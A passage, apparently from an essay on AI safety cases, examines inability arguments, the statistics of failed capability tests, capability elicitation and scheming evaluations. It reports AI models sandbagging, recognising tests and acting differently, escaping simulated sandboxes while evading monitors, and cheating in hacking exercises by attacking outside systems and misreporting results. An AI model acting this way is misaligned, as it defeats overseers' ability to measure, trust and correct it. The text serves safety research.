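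The template asks for proxies on which performance correlates with the real skill. That requirement is too weak, because the argument depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the proxy. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, the model fails the proxy, and a harmless model would fail it 95% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 4% if a dangerous model would fail 10% of the time, but only to about 18% if it would fail half the time. The developer sees the same score in both cases and usually has little idea which failure rate applies. It could learn something by giving the proxy to people who break into systems professionally. If many of them fail, the proxy is bad, though a model's strengths may differ from theirs.

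### Whether the list of threat models is complete

The argument also depends on the inference that the developer has considered every important threat model. Its defenders can point out that a short list is enough if it includes the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that fails at those should also fail at harder ones the developer overlooked. Cybersecurity also has a long record of real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues chose it partly because researchers understand its threat models relatively well.

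But "easiest" usually means easiest for a person. Writing a different deceptive email to each of a million people would take a criminal gang years, while a language model that is poor at hacking might do it in a day. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats a similar problem as an unresolved defeater of claims that an AI system is unable to scheme: the system may use strategies that no human uses, so comparing it with human skill levels may understate the risk.

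Developers can also miss threat models that span more than one risk category. Google DeepMind's safety framework has separate categories for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that these leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also pursuing aims of its own. Separate teams could test thoroughly for misuse and for misalignment and still miss this combination.

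Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that threat modelling is complete, and Goemans and colleagues say this kind of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend using reviewers whose explicit goal is to find holes, and cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Such reviewers can show that a list of threats is incomplete by adding to it, but they can't prove it complete by finding nothing to add. Completeness is therefore the weaker of the two inferences, because a developer can at least improve a proxy task by making it easier.

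### What a record of failures can show

Even with a perfect proxy and a complete list, a developer has to decide how many failures are enough to show that a model is too weak. Under the template, a model can succeed sometimes, as long as it scores no higher than the apprentices, but the mathematics is simplest for a model that always fails.

Suppose a model attempts a task n times and never succeeds. If its true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

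p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. For 100 failures, the bound is 2.95%. (Statisticians often use 3/n as an approximation, known as the rule of three.)

As with repeated attempts to escape a sandbox, an actor's chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Substituting the bound for p gives:

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

The result depends only on the ratio of the actor's attempts to the tester's. The table shows the highest chance of success still possible after 100 straight failures, and how many straight failures a tester would need to lower that chance to 1%.

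| Attempts by the actor | Upper bound after 100 failures | Failures needed for a bound of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.95% | 299 |
| 10 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | about 300,000 |

The figure in the third row is 95%, even though the model has just failed 100 times, because a model at the upper bound has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, whoever runs it. If that happened in the test, the actor's next 100 attempts still have a 95% chance of including a success. A test with no successes is therefore weak evidence that someone who can try as often as the tester did will fail.

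These figures are upper bounds, and the true chance could be zero. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely and then saw 100 failures would estimate a 9% chance that an actor succeeds at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 100 attempts. That starting assumption is too pessimistic for a task far beyond the model's abilities, but a developer who prefers a more favorable one has to justify it with something other than the 100 failures.

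The number of attempts depends on the actor and the harm. The template gives its data analyst a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. If each attempt costs $2 in computing, that pays for 500 attempts. An attack that alerts the victim when it fails may allow only one or two, and an attempt to make a biological weapon could take months. A hundred clean failures are much more reassuring about harms that allow so few attempts.

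No realistic number of tests can rule out very rare successes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests that look for harmful outputs, but the same mathematics applies to failed attacks. By Kaur's formula, 100,000 trials without a success would not double the odds that the true rate is one in 200,000 rather than one in 100,000. An actor who can make a million attempts would very probably succeed at least once at either rate.

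### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the test tasks are like the real ones. Tests often break the first two assumptions. Suppose the 100 failures come from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always does the same thing when it repeats a task. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the success rate for a new task rises from 2.95% to 26%.

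Success rates vary a lot between tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of ordinary banking work, gave several models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its two settings, the best model passed eight of the tasks on every attempt and never passed five others. Testers who want to learn about a model's general ability should therefore test it on many different tasks before repeating any.

Dependence can also make an actor's repeated attempts less useful. Suppose the model always succeeds in breaking into 2.95% of companies and always fails with the rest. An attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen company has a 2.95% chance of getting in, however many times they try, but one who moves to another company after each failure has a 95% chance of getting into at least one of 100. The calculation is therefore most worrying when attackers don't mind whom they hit, as is true of many criminals.

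Real attackers may also learn from their failures, which raises their success rate as they go and makes the bound too low. The bound can likewise be too low when an attack has several stages and a failure at one does not undo the earlier ones. For example, an intruder with a foothold in a company's network may be able to try the next computer repeatedly without breaking in again.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a real test record to work out how much this matters. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided tasks into milestones and started the model from a prepared position at each one, which gives testers some information about tasks that are too long for the model to finish. On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper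 limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task in a single trial.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated from the test record how many attempts an actor could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the actor back to the start, but only ten if the actor keeps all progress.

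Forty failures in total are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of finishing if each failure erases all progress, but a 98% chance if progress is kept. The test results are the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on milestones in a safety case has to specify how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt.

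This method can also fail when the stages of an attack share a cause of success, just as two sandbox barriers can fail together if they depend on the same package store. If both stages succeed only against targets that run a certain outdated program, multiplying their success rates makes the attack look much less likely to succeed than it is. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can understate how often models complete the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' calculation assumes that the model does no better in deployment than from the testers' prepared positions, and the tests do not check this.

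Testers can learn more from each trial by choosing tasks that separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Kaur gives the example of a test that detects a problem in 90% of trials if it exists and raises a false alarm in 10% if it doesn't. One clean trial then shifts the odds ninefold toward safety. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift them as far in a test that has to distinguish a model that shows the problem once in 1,000 prompts from one that shows it once in 2,000. This is another reason to use easier tasks in capability tests. If any model capable of a serious attack would nearly always solve a simple exercise, a few failures on different exercises of that kind are stronger evidence of weakness than thousands of failures on an exercise that even a dangerous model would seldom solve.

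### What researchers have done with the template

Goemans and colleagues offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could be false in practice. AISI thought the template gave "a good and indicative argument" for systems with low enough capabilities, and invited developers to apply it to real systems. It said that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because errors in the proxies and thresholds then matter more. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are far too capable for a developer to use the template.

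Barrett and colleagues tried to measure how much confidence such a case deserves. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst, estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to be true. The copies put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model could resist the testers' training, at 19%. These numbers are a small model's guesses about a template, and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to resolve most of the doubts with further work.

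Their arithmetic is more useful. They divided one small part of the case, the claim that a developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days, into seven components. If the claim needs all seven and they are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. At 90% each, confidence in the claim falls to 48%. The method penalizes careful authors, because each extra assumption they state lowers the total, but leaving an assumption unstated would not make it more likely to be true.

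Later work has moved away from relying on inability alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* starts from DeepMind's case that a model is unable to scheme and adds many control measures. It finds that many of the defeaters would defeat an inability argument on its own but would weaken the combined case less, and it says there is a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether.

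## Whether failing a test shows that a model cannot do the task

Testers can use a record of failures to estimate how often a model would fail again under the same conditions. They learn much less about how it would do with a clearer prompt or better tools. An inability argument has to cover those conditions too, because people who misuse the model will choose them.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English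 dictionary is not. A failed test shows only that the model did not exhibit the capability. To show that the model does not possess it, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

That definition suits a model that outsiders can use only by typing prompts. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train it further, so the developer of an open model also has to rule out that further training would enable it to do the task.

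### Why a model may fail a task it can do

A model may fail a test of a task it can do because the prompt is unclear or in a format it handles badly. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The scaffold may also lack a necessary tool, or the model may use up its computing budget halfway through. The task may also be broken. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking exercise that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve.

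A model may also fail a test because it refuses to do the task. In tests that AISI published in December 2026, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the model refused in 64% of all runs, even though AISI was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it succeeded in only about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% figure is the better measure of what the model can do, because the 16% figure also depends on how often it refused.

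Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks. It refuses 25, runs out of time on 20, and fails 20 after a full attempt. The other five tasks are broken. A reported score of 30% would be accurate, but the model solved 60% of the working tasks that it attempted in full. If it could also have solved every task that it refused or did not finish, its score on the 95 working tasks would be 79%.

Finally, the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on purpose. This can happen even if the model is not scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a failed attempt to erase dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that a malicious developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

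### Elicitation, from better prompts to further training

Testers use elicitation to try to rule out these explanations, and the easiest method is to change the prompt. They can rewrite the instructions, add a few worked examples and try several versions. If no version improves the score, a bad prompt becomes a less likely explanation, although another prompt might still have worked.

Testers can give the model more tools, a better scaffold, more computing time and more attempts. A sensible approach is to keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the result depends as much on the budget as on the model.

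Developers can rule out open refusals by training the model to comply with harmful requests, or by testing a version that never learned to refuse. However, either version can still give poor answers.

A stronger method is reinforcement learning on the task itself. The model makes many attempts, a person or program grades them, and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. Testers do not need to know the correct answer in advance if they can recognise a good one. But if the model never succeeds, training has no successes to strengthen, and the testers still cannot tell whether the model was unable or unwilling.

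The strongest method for recovering a skill the model already has is supervised fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If the score stays low after fine-tuning, the model probably lacked the skill. A higher score is ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model something new. This ambiguity matters little for a model with public weights, because if one correct example is enough to teach it a dangerous skill, a misuser can supply that example.

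The earlier methods are still needed alongside training. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, or from a very large training run that teaches it new skills. No form of elicitation can fix a broken task, so someone has to solve each task first to confirm that it can be done.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers can recover it

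Testers rarely know what a model can do, so they can't tell whether they have elicited its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

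On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds too, sometimes even when a different password hid those abilities.

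The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but never reached its full hidden ability, however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability if the weak examples gave it a good enough start. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was effective for the models of 2024 but might be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. Their models were small, mostly with about seven billion parameters.

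In these experiments the researchers knew that every model was hiding something, whereas testers in a real evaluation do not know whether a model is. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, studied this harder situation with a game. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability unless given a password. The other three hid nothing, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer. A second team of three or four testers had to work out which models were hiding something.

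The testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model hiding an ability.

| Model | Hiding an ability? | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
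| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules probably led them to exaggerate their percentages, because they could win only by giving at least 90% to every model that was hiding something and at most 50% to the others. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed.

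The testers had relied mostly on prompts. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, because they thought a model with a hidden ability would improve by a surprising amount. Yew, which was honest, improved more than Cedar. Yew was a copy of a small model that the testers had for comparison, with extra layers added that did nothing. The testers expected such a large model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Developers who trust a scaling trend could make the same error with a model that is just worse than they predicted.

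The testers also used probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but the testers did not trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason to doubt the probes, which also reacted to harmless quirks in other models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites newer work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes varied from model to model and generalised poorly across kinds of deception.

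Training on one correct solution worked much better. It raised Cedar's scores above the level the password unlocked, and the testers identified the model. They had no time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only 13, so the training had also improved the model. On tic-tac-toe, one example brought most models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Even Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

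So one example was enough to recover the hidden abilities, but not to show reliably which models had been hiding them. Recovery is more useful for a safety case, because a developer can use the score after training to judge how dangerous a model is, whatever caused the earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging.

Training Cedar on one task generally improved it on others, but examples from other tasks barely improved Oak's hacking. Training the models not to refuse brought refusals close to zero but recovered none of the hidden ability, and most scores fell. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues had succeeded with this type of training and also found that a few demonstrations could recover locked abilities. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work often used examples much closer to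 the test tasks.

The most effective training is hard to use for dangerous skills, because it requires a correct example of what the developer hopes the model can't do. A developer can use examples from a harmless proxy task, but Oak shows that a model may improve on one task while still withholding its ability on another. Open-ended work such as scientific research may have no single correct solution to show the model.

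The game had only one team of testers, and both models with hidden abilities came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B. A password lock may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model works out for itself. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses this objection. If a hidden ability is trivial to recover, success shows that the test model was weak and gives little evidence about whether the method would work on a more capable one. The experimenters must also confirm that the ability is still there, or testers may try to recover something the model has lost.

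*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) still treats fine-tuning as enough to recover a hidden ability if the evaluator has access to the model's weights. That matches the experiments so far, but many outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model, so they cannot use fine-tuning, the method with the best record of recovering hidden abilities. If they fail to find a dangerous ability, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than the same result from a developer who has trained the model on the task.

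### When a model suspects a test

To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise them. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and warns that a model that detects a test might underperform or behave better than usual.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one alignment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

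A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it is not, or may decide that it is and behave as before. Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect of this awareness. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

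In November 2026, peralice measured how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one environment for this comparison, and calls the findings very tentative.

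Hsu and Arnesen (2026), of OpenAI, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large difference, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. These findings are compatible with peralice's experiment, because peralice's sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured. All six models Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Awareness of being evaluated does not always make a model look safer, and some of the models may have misunderstood what the test was for.

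A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of conduct more directly than tests of ability. A conduct test is supposed to show what the model would do in real use, so good behavior is much less reassuring if the model guessed that it was being tested. In an ability test, testers want the model's best work and can tell it openly that it is taking a test. Awareness is a problem there only if the model has some reason to do badly.

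Testers who suspect that a model is holding back on a coding test can train it on correct solutions and see how far its score rises. This method doesn't work for tests of conduct, because training the model on the right answers would change the conduct that the testers wanted to measure.

A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly undermines reassuring results, in tests of both ability and conduct. A model that completes a dangerous task is able to do it, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Bad conduct also remains informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. But failure is the reassuring result in a test of ability, and an inability argument depends on it, so awareness can undermine the argument.

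Reading a model's reasoning can help show whether it failed a test deliberately, but this check is getting weaker because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The previous best was about six minutes. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. So far, AISI's findings show that models notice tests and can reason more without writing it down. They do not show that models are deliberately failing tests of dangerous skills.

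### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. AISI counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal by breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked for this in its hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. In the exercise that nobody could solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

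Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was unreliable, because they did not always disclose what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI used another model to search the transcripts and treats its counts as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some cases.

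An inflated score can weaken an inability argument, even though it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers often compare a new model with an older one that they consider safe. If the older model's score came partly from cheating, the new model can be considerably more capable and still appear to be at the same level.

Correcting for cheating can lead testers to underestimate a model. If they mark every run that used a forbidden shortcut as a failure, they may miss that the model could have solved the task without the shortcut. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again. The cheating may itself be evidence of ability, since a model that breaks into the testing system has shown some hacking skill.

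Finding the shortcuts takes work. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes scores and believes no model has cheated successfully in its reported results, but a reviewer can be fooled. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. AISI warns that the extra checking delays results and can in the worst case invalidate an evaluation, and says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

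### What a reader needs to know about the elicitation

Readers cannot tell from a score alone whether the testers got the model's best performance. The developer should say which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and tools, and how much computing time and how many attempts it allowed for each task. The report should also show whether the score was still rising at the largest budget, and should count refusals, crashes, unfinished runs and broken tasks separately. Souly, Kirk and colleagues do this well for a test of conduct in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but disclosed that two of the four models had frequently refused to take part.

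If the testers trained the model, readers need to know how many examples they used, who or what wrote them, and whether they came from the same task as the test. Readers also need to know what the testers did not have time to try, because in the auditing game lack of time was the difference between catching Oak and clearing it. The report should say how the testers looked for cheating and how many runs they excluded. For evaluation awareness, it should show how results change when the model believes or disbelieves that it is being tested, as cheema asks, and not only how often the subject comes up.

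A developer could also try its elicitation methods on a model known to have a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues have published their models for this purpose. If the methods fail to recover the ability, a low score on the real model is weak evidence that it cannot do the task. If they succeed, the result is only mildly encouraging, because an ability hidden in the real model may be harder to recover.

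All this is expensive, and developers can reply that they don't need perfect elicitation, only better elicitation than the people who might misuse the model could manage. The data analyst in the template by Goemans and colleagues has a small budget, while the developer has the weights, the computers and a staff of specialists. If the specialists can't get the model to complete even an easy version of an attack, the analyst probably can't either. This is a good argument when outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, provided that the developer uses its advantages and doesn't just spend two days trying prompts.

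The argument gets weaker as the number of people trying to misuse the model grows. A team of testers may be better than any single outsider and still miss a prompt that one of 100,000 outsiders finds and posts online. Some outsiders may also have expert knowledge, or correct examples of the task, that the testers lack.

A model might withhold an ability during testing and use it later. Showing that testers are better than misusers at drawing out the model's abilities does not address this concern, because the model would not need a clever prompt from anyone. The developer has to show that its testers could have overcome the model's own attempt to fail.

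## The claim that a model is too weak to scheme

To fail a test on purpose without anyone noticing, a model needs a motive, some understanding that it is being tested, and enough skill to make the failure look genuine. If a developer can show that the model lacks the understanding or the skill, its motives matter much less.

Deliberate failure is one example of scheming. Balesni and colleagues define a scheming model as one that has objectives its developer did not intend, conceals them, and pursues them through multi-step plans. Suppose an AI company uses a model to prepare training data for the next one, and the model's objective is to pass its aims on to its successor. If it rewrites the data openly, it is misaligned but not scheming, and staff can undo the damage. A scheming model would alter a few examples at a time and work honestly whenever staff were likely to check.

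Earlier writers mostly used "scheming" for deception during training. Balesni and colleagues also include plans that a model forms while people are using it, because developers would need similar defences against both.

### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm by scheming

Balesni and colleagues break the risk down into three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

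The vertical bar means "given that". If there is a 20% chance that a model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 5% chance that it causes unacceptable harm if it does, the overall risk is 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues offered the formula as a way to organise an argument, and thought any actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated.

A developer who argues scheming inability tries to show that the first probability is low because the model does not know enough about its situation or cannot reason well enough about it. A developer who argues harm inability accepts that the model may scheme, but tries to show that the last probability is low even without safeguards. If that probability is low only because of safeguards, Balesni and colleagues call the argument harm control.

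Harm inability is difficult to defend for a model that works inside an AI company, because the model could do unacceptable harm without a weapon. Balesni and colleagues include significantly delaying safety research and poisoning a successor's training data without anyone noticing. A model that is useful for coding and experiments can also write subtly bad code and run misleading experiments. Its developer will probably have to argue that the model could not do so covertly, which is again a claim about its ability to scheme.

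The claim that a model cannot scheme also supports every other claim that it is too weak to be dangerous. A model that cannot scheme cannot strategically hide its skill at biology or hacking, so testers have one less reason to doubt its low scores. If the developer can no longer rule out scheming, all those scores become less reassuring.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered a misaligned model used inside the company, which might sabotage code or research, or steer people into bad decisions. Their argument depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as what its software lets it do and who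 checks its work.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument's premises are that severe harm through scheming requires both stealth and awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them. It concludes that the model will not cause severe harm through scheming. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the only doubt is whether the premises are true.

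The second premise holds if the model lacks either ability. DeepMind tested for both, but this may provide less of a safety margin than it seems to, because a poor scaffold or a model that held back could have hidden both abilities.

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company watches its AI systems at least as closely, an AI would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus among experts.

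The comparison with employees means this is not purely an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold with every restriction removed, but DeepMind assumed that staff would be checking the model's work. If they stopped checking, even a clumsy attempt at sabotage could succeed. The case therefore doesn't show that a stolen copy of the model would be safe. Like the argument for a sandbox, it rests on the model being too weak to get past a particular barrier.

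### Five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness

Each of the five stealth tests gives the model a devious objective and checks whether the model can achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. Others involve hiding evidence, getting text past a monitor or influencing a person's decision. In the eleven awareness tests, the model usually has to notice something about its own set-up, such as a limit in its settings, to finish an ordinary task.

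The thresholds differ because the premise requires stealth on par with top humans but only basic awareness. DeepMind compared the stealth scores with those of people who attempted the same tasks, and set a minimum pass rate for awareness. It called the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised taking the human scores "with a pinch of salt" because they came from very few people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the tests that required the most concealment, and it failed most of the awareness tests. The exception was influence, where the models DeepMind tested swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected this to hold for immediate successors within four months.

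Google has since repeated the tests on newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) covers a version that spends more computing time on reasoning. Deep Think passed three of the 11 awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests it was given. Google left out the fifth stealth test because earlier models had passed it, and assumed that Deep Think would too. Deep Think did as well as people at breaking rules in the customer-support test and almost as well at hiding evidence.

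Gemini 3 Pro passed three awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It did better than its predecessors on two of the awareness tests but much worse on one of the stealth tests. Google ran these tests on an earlier version of the model, which it considered similar to the final one. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its misalignment tests without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the danger threshold.

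### How Google has used the argument since

Google DeepMind used this argument for Gemini 3 Pro after outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

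Google also said it had set no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these tests, because the research was at an early stage. It was willing to use the tests to set aside a finding of deception, but had not said what score would have made the model too risky to release.

Other outside testers looked more directly at harm. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own through such sabotage while in use inside the company. This evidence doesn't depend on the theory that severe harm requires two particular abilities.

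Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, described its thresholds for misalignment in September 2025 as exploratory and for illustration only. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, set a level for stealth and situational awareness that has consequences. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model, without extra safeguards, could significantly undermine human control. The inability argument is now part of Google's formal policy, which accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of the framework's levels because such a model should lack the abilities that harm requires.

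Once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering its own defences and the model's abilities and inclinations. Google defines the level in almost the same words as an older "critical" level. But it now calls the level "tracked", a category for significant rather than severe harm, and no longer requires a safety case when a model reaches it.

For a model above the level, Google can accept the risk if it considers the model very unlikely to have the necessary inclinations. That would be a trustworthiness argument, and the published evidence for it is mixed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the scenarios tried harder to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.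 The scenarios were designed to test for sabotage, so these rates don't estimate misconduct in ordinary use. But the models usually behaved more safely when they recognised a test, so the results may understate their tendency to misbehave.

### What six outside reviewers could and could not see

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the most thorough published criticism of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which a case is complete only when no credible doubt could still change its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

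The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mostly from published documents. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They did not know whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also had no details of the oversight that the first premise depends on, such as who reviews the model's work and who can shut it down.

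DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also diagrammed how such a system might look in use, with 11 components including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself.

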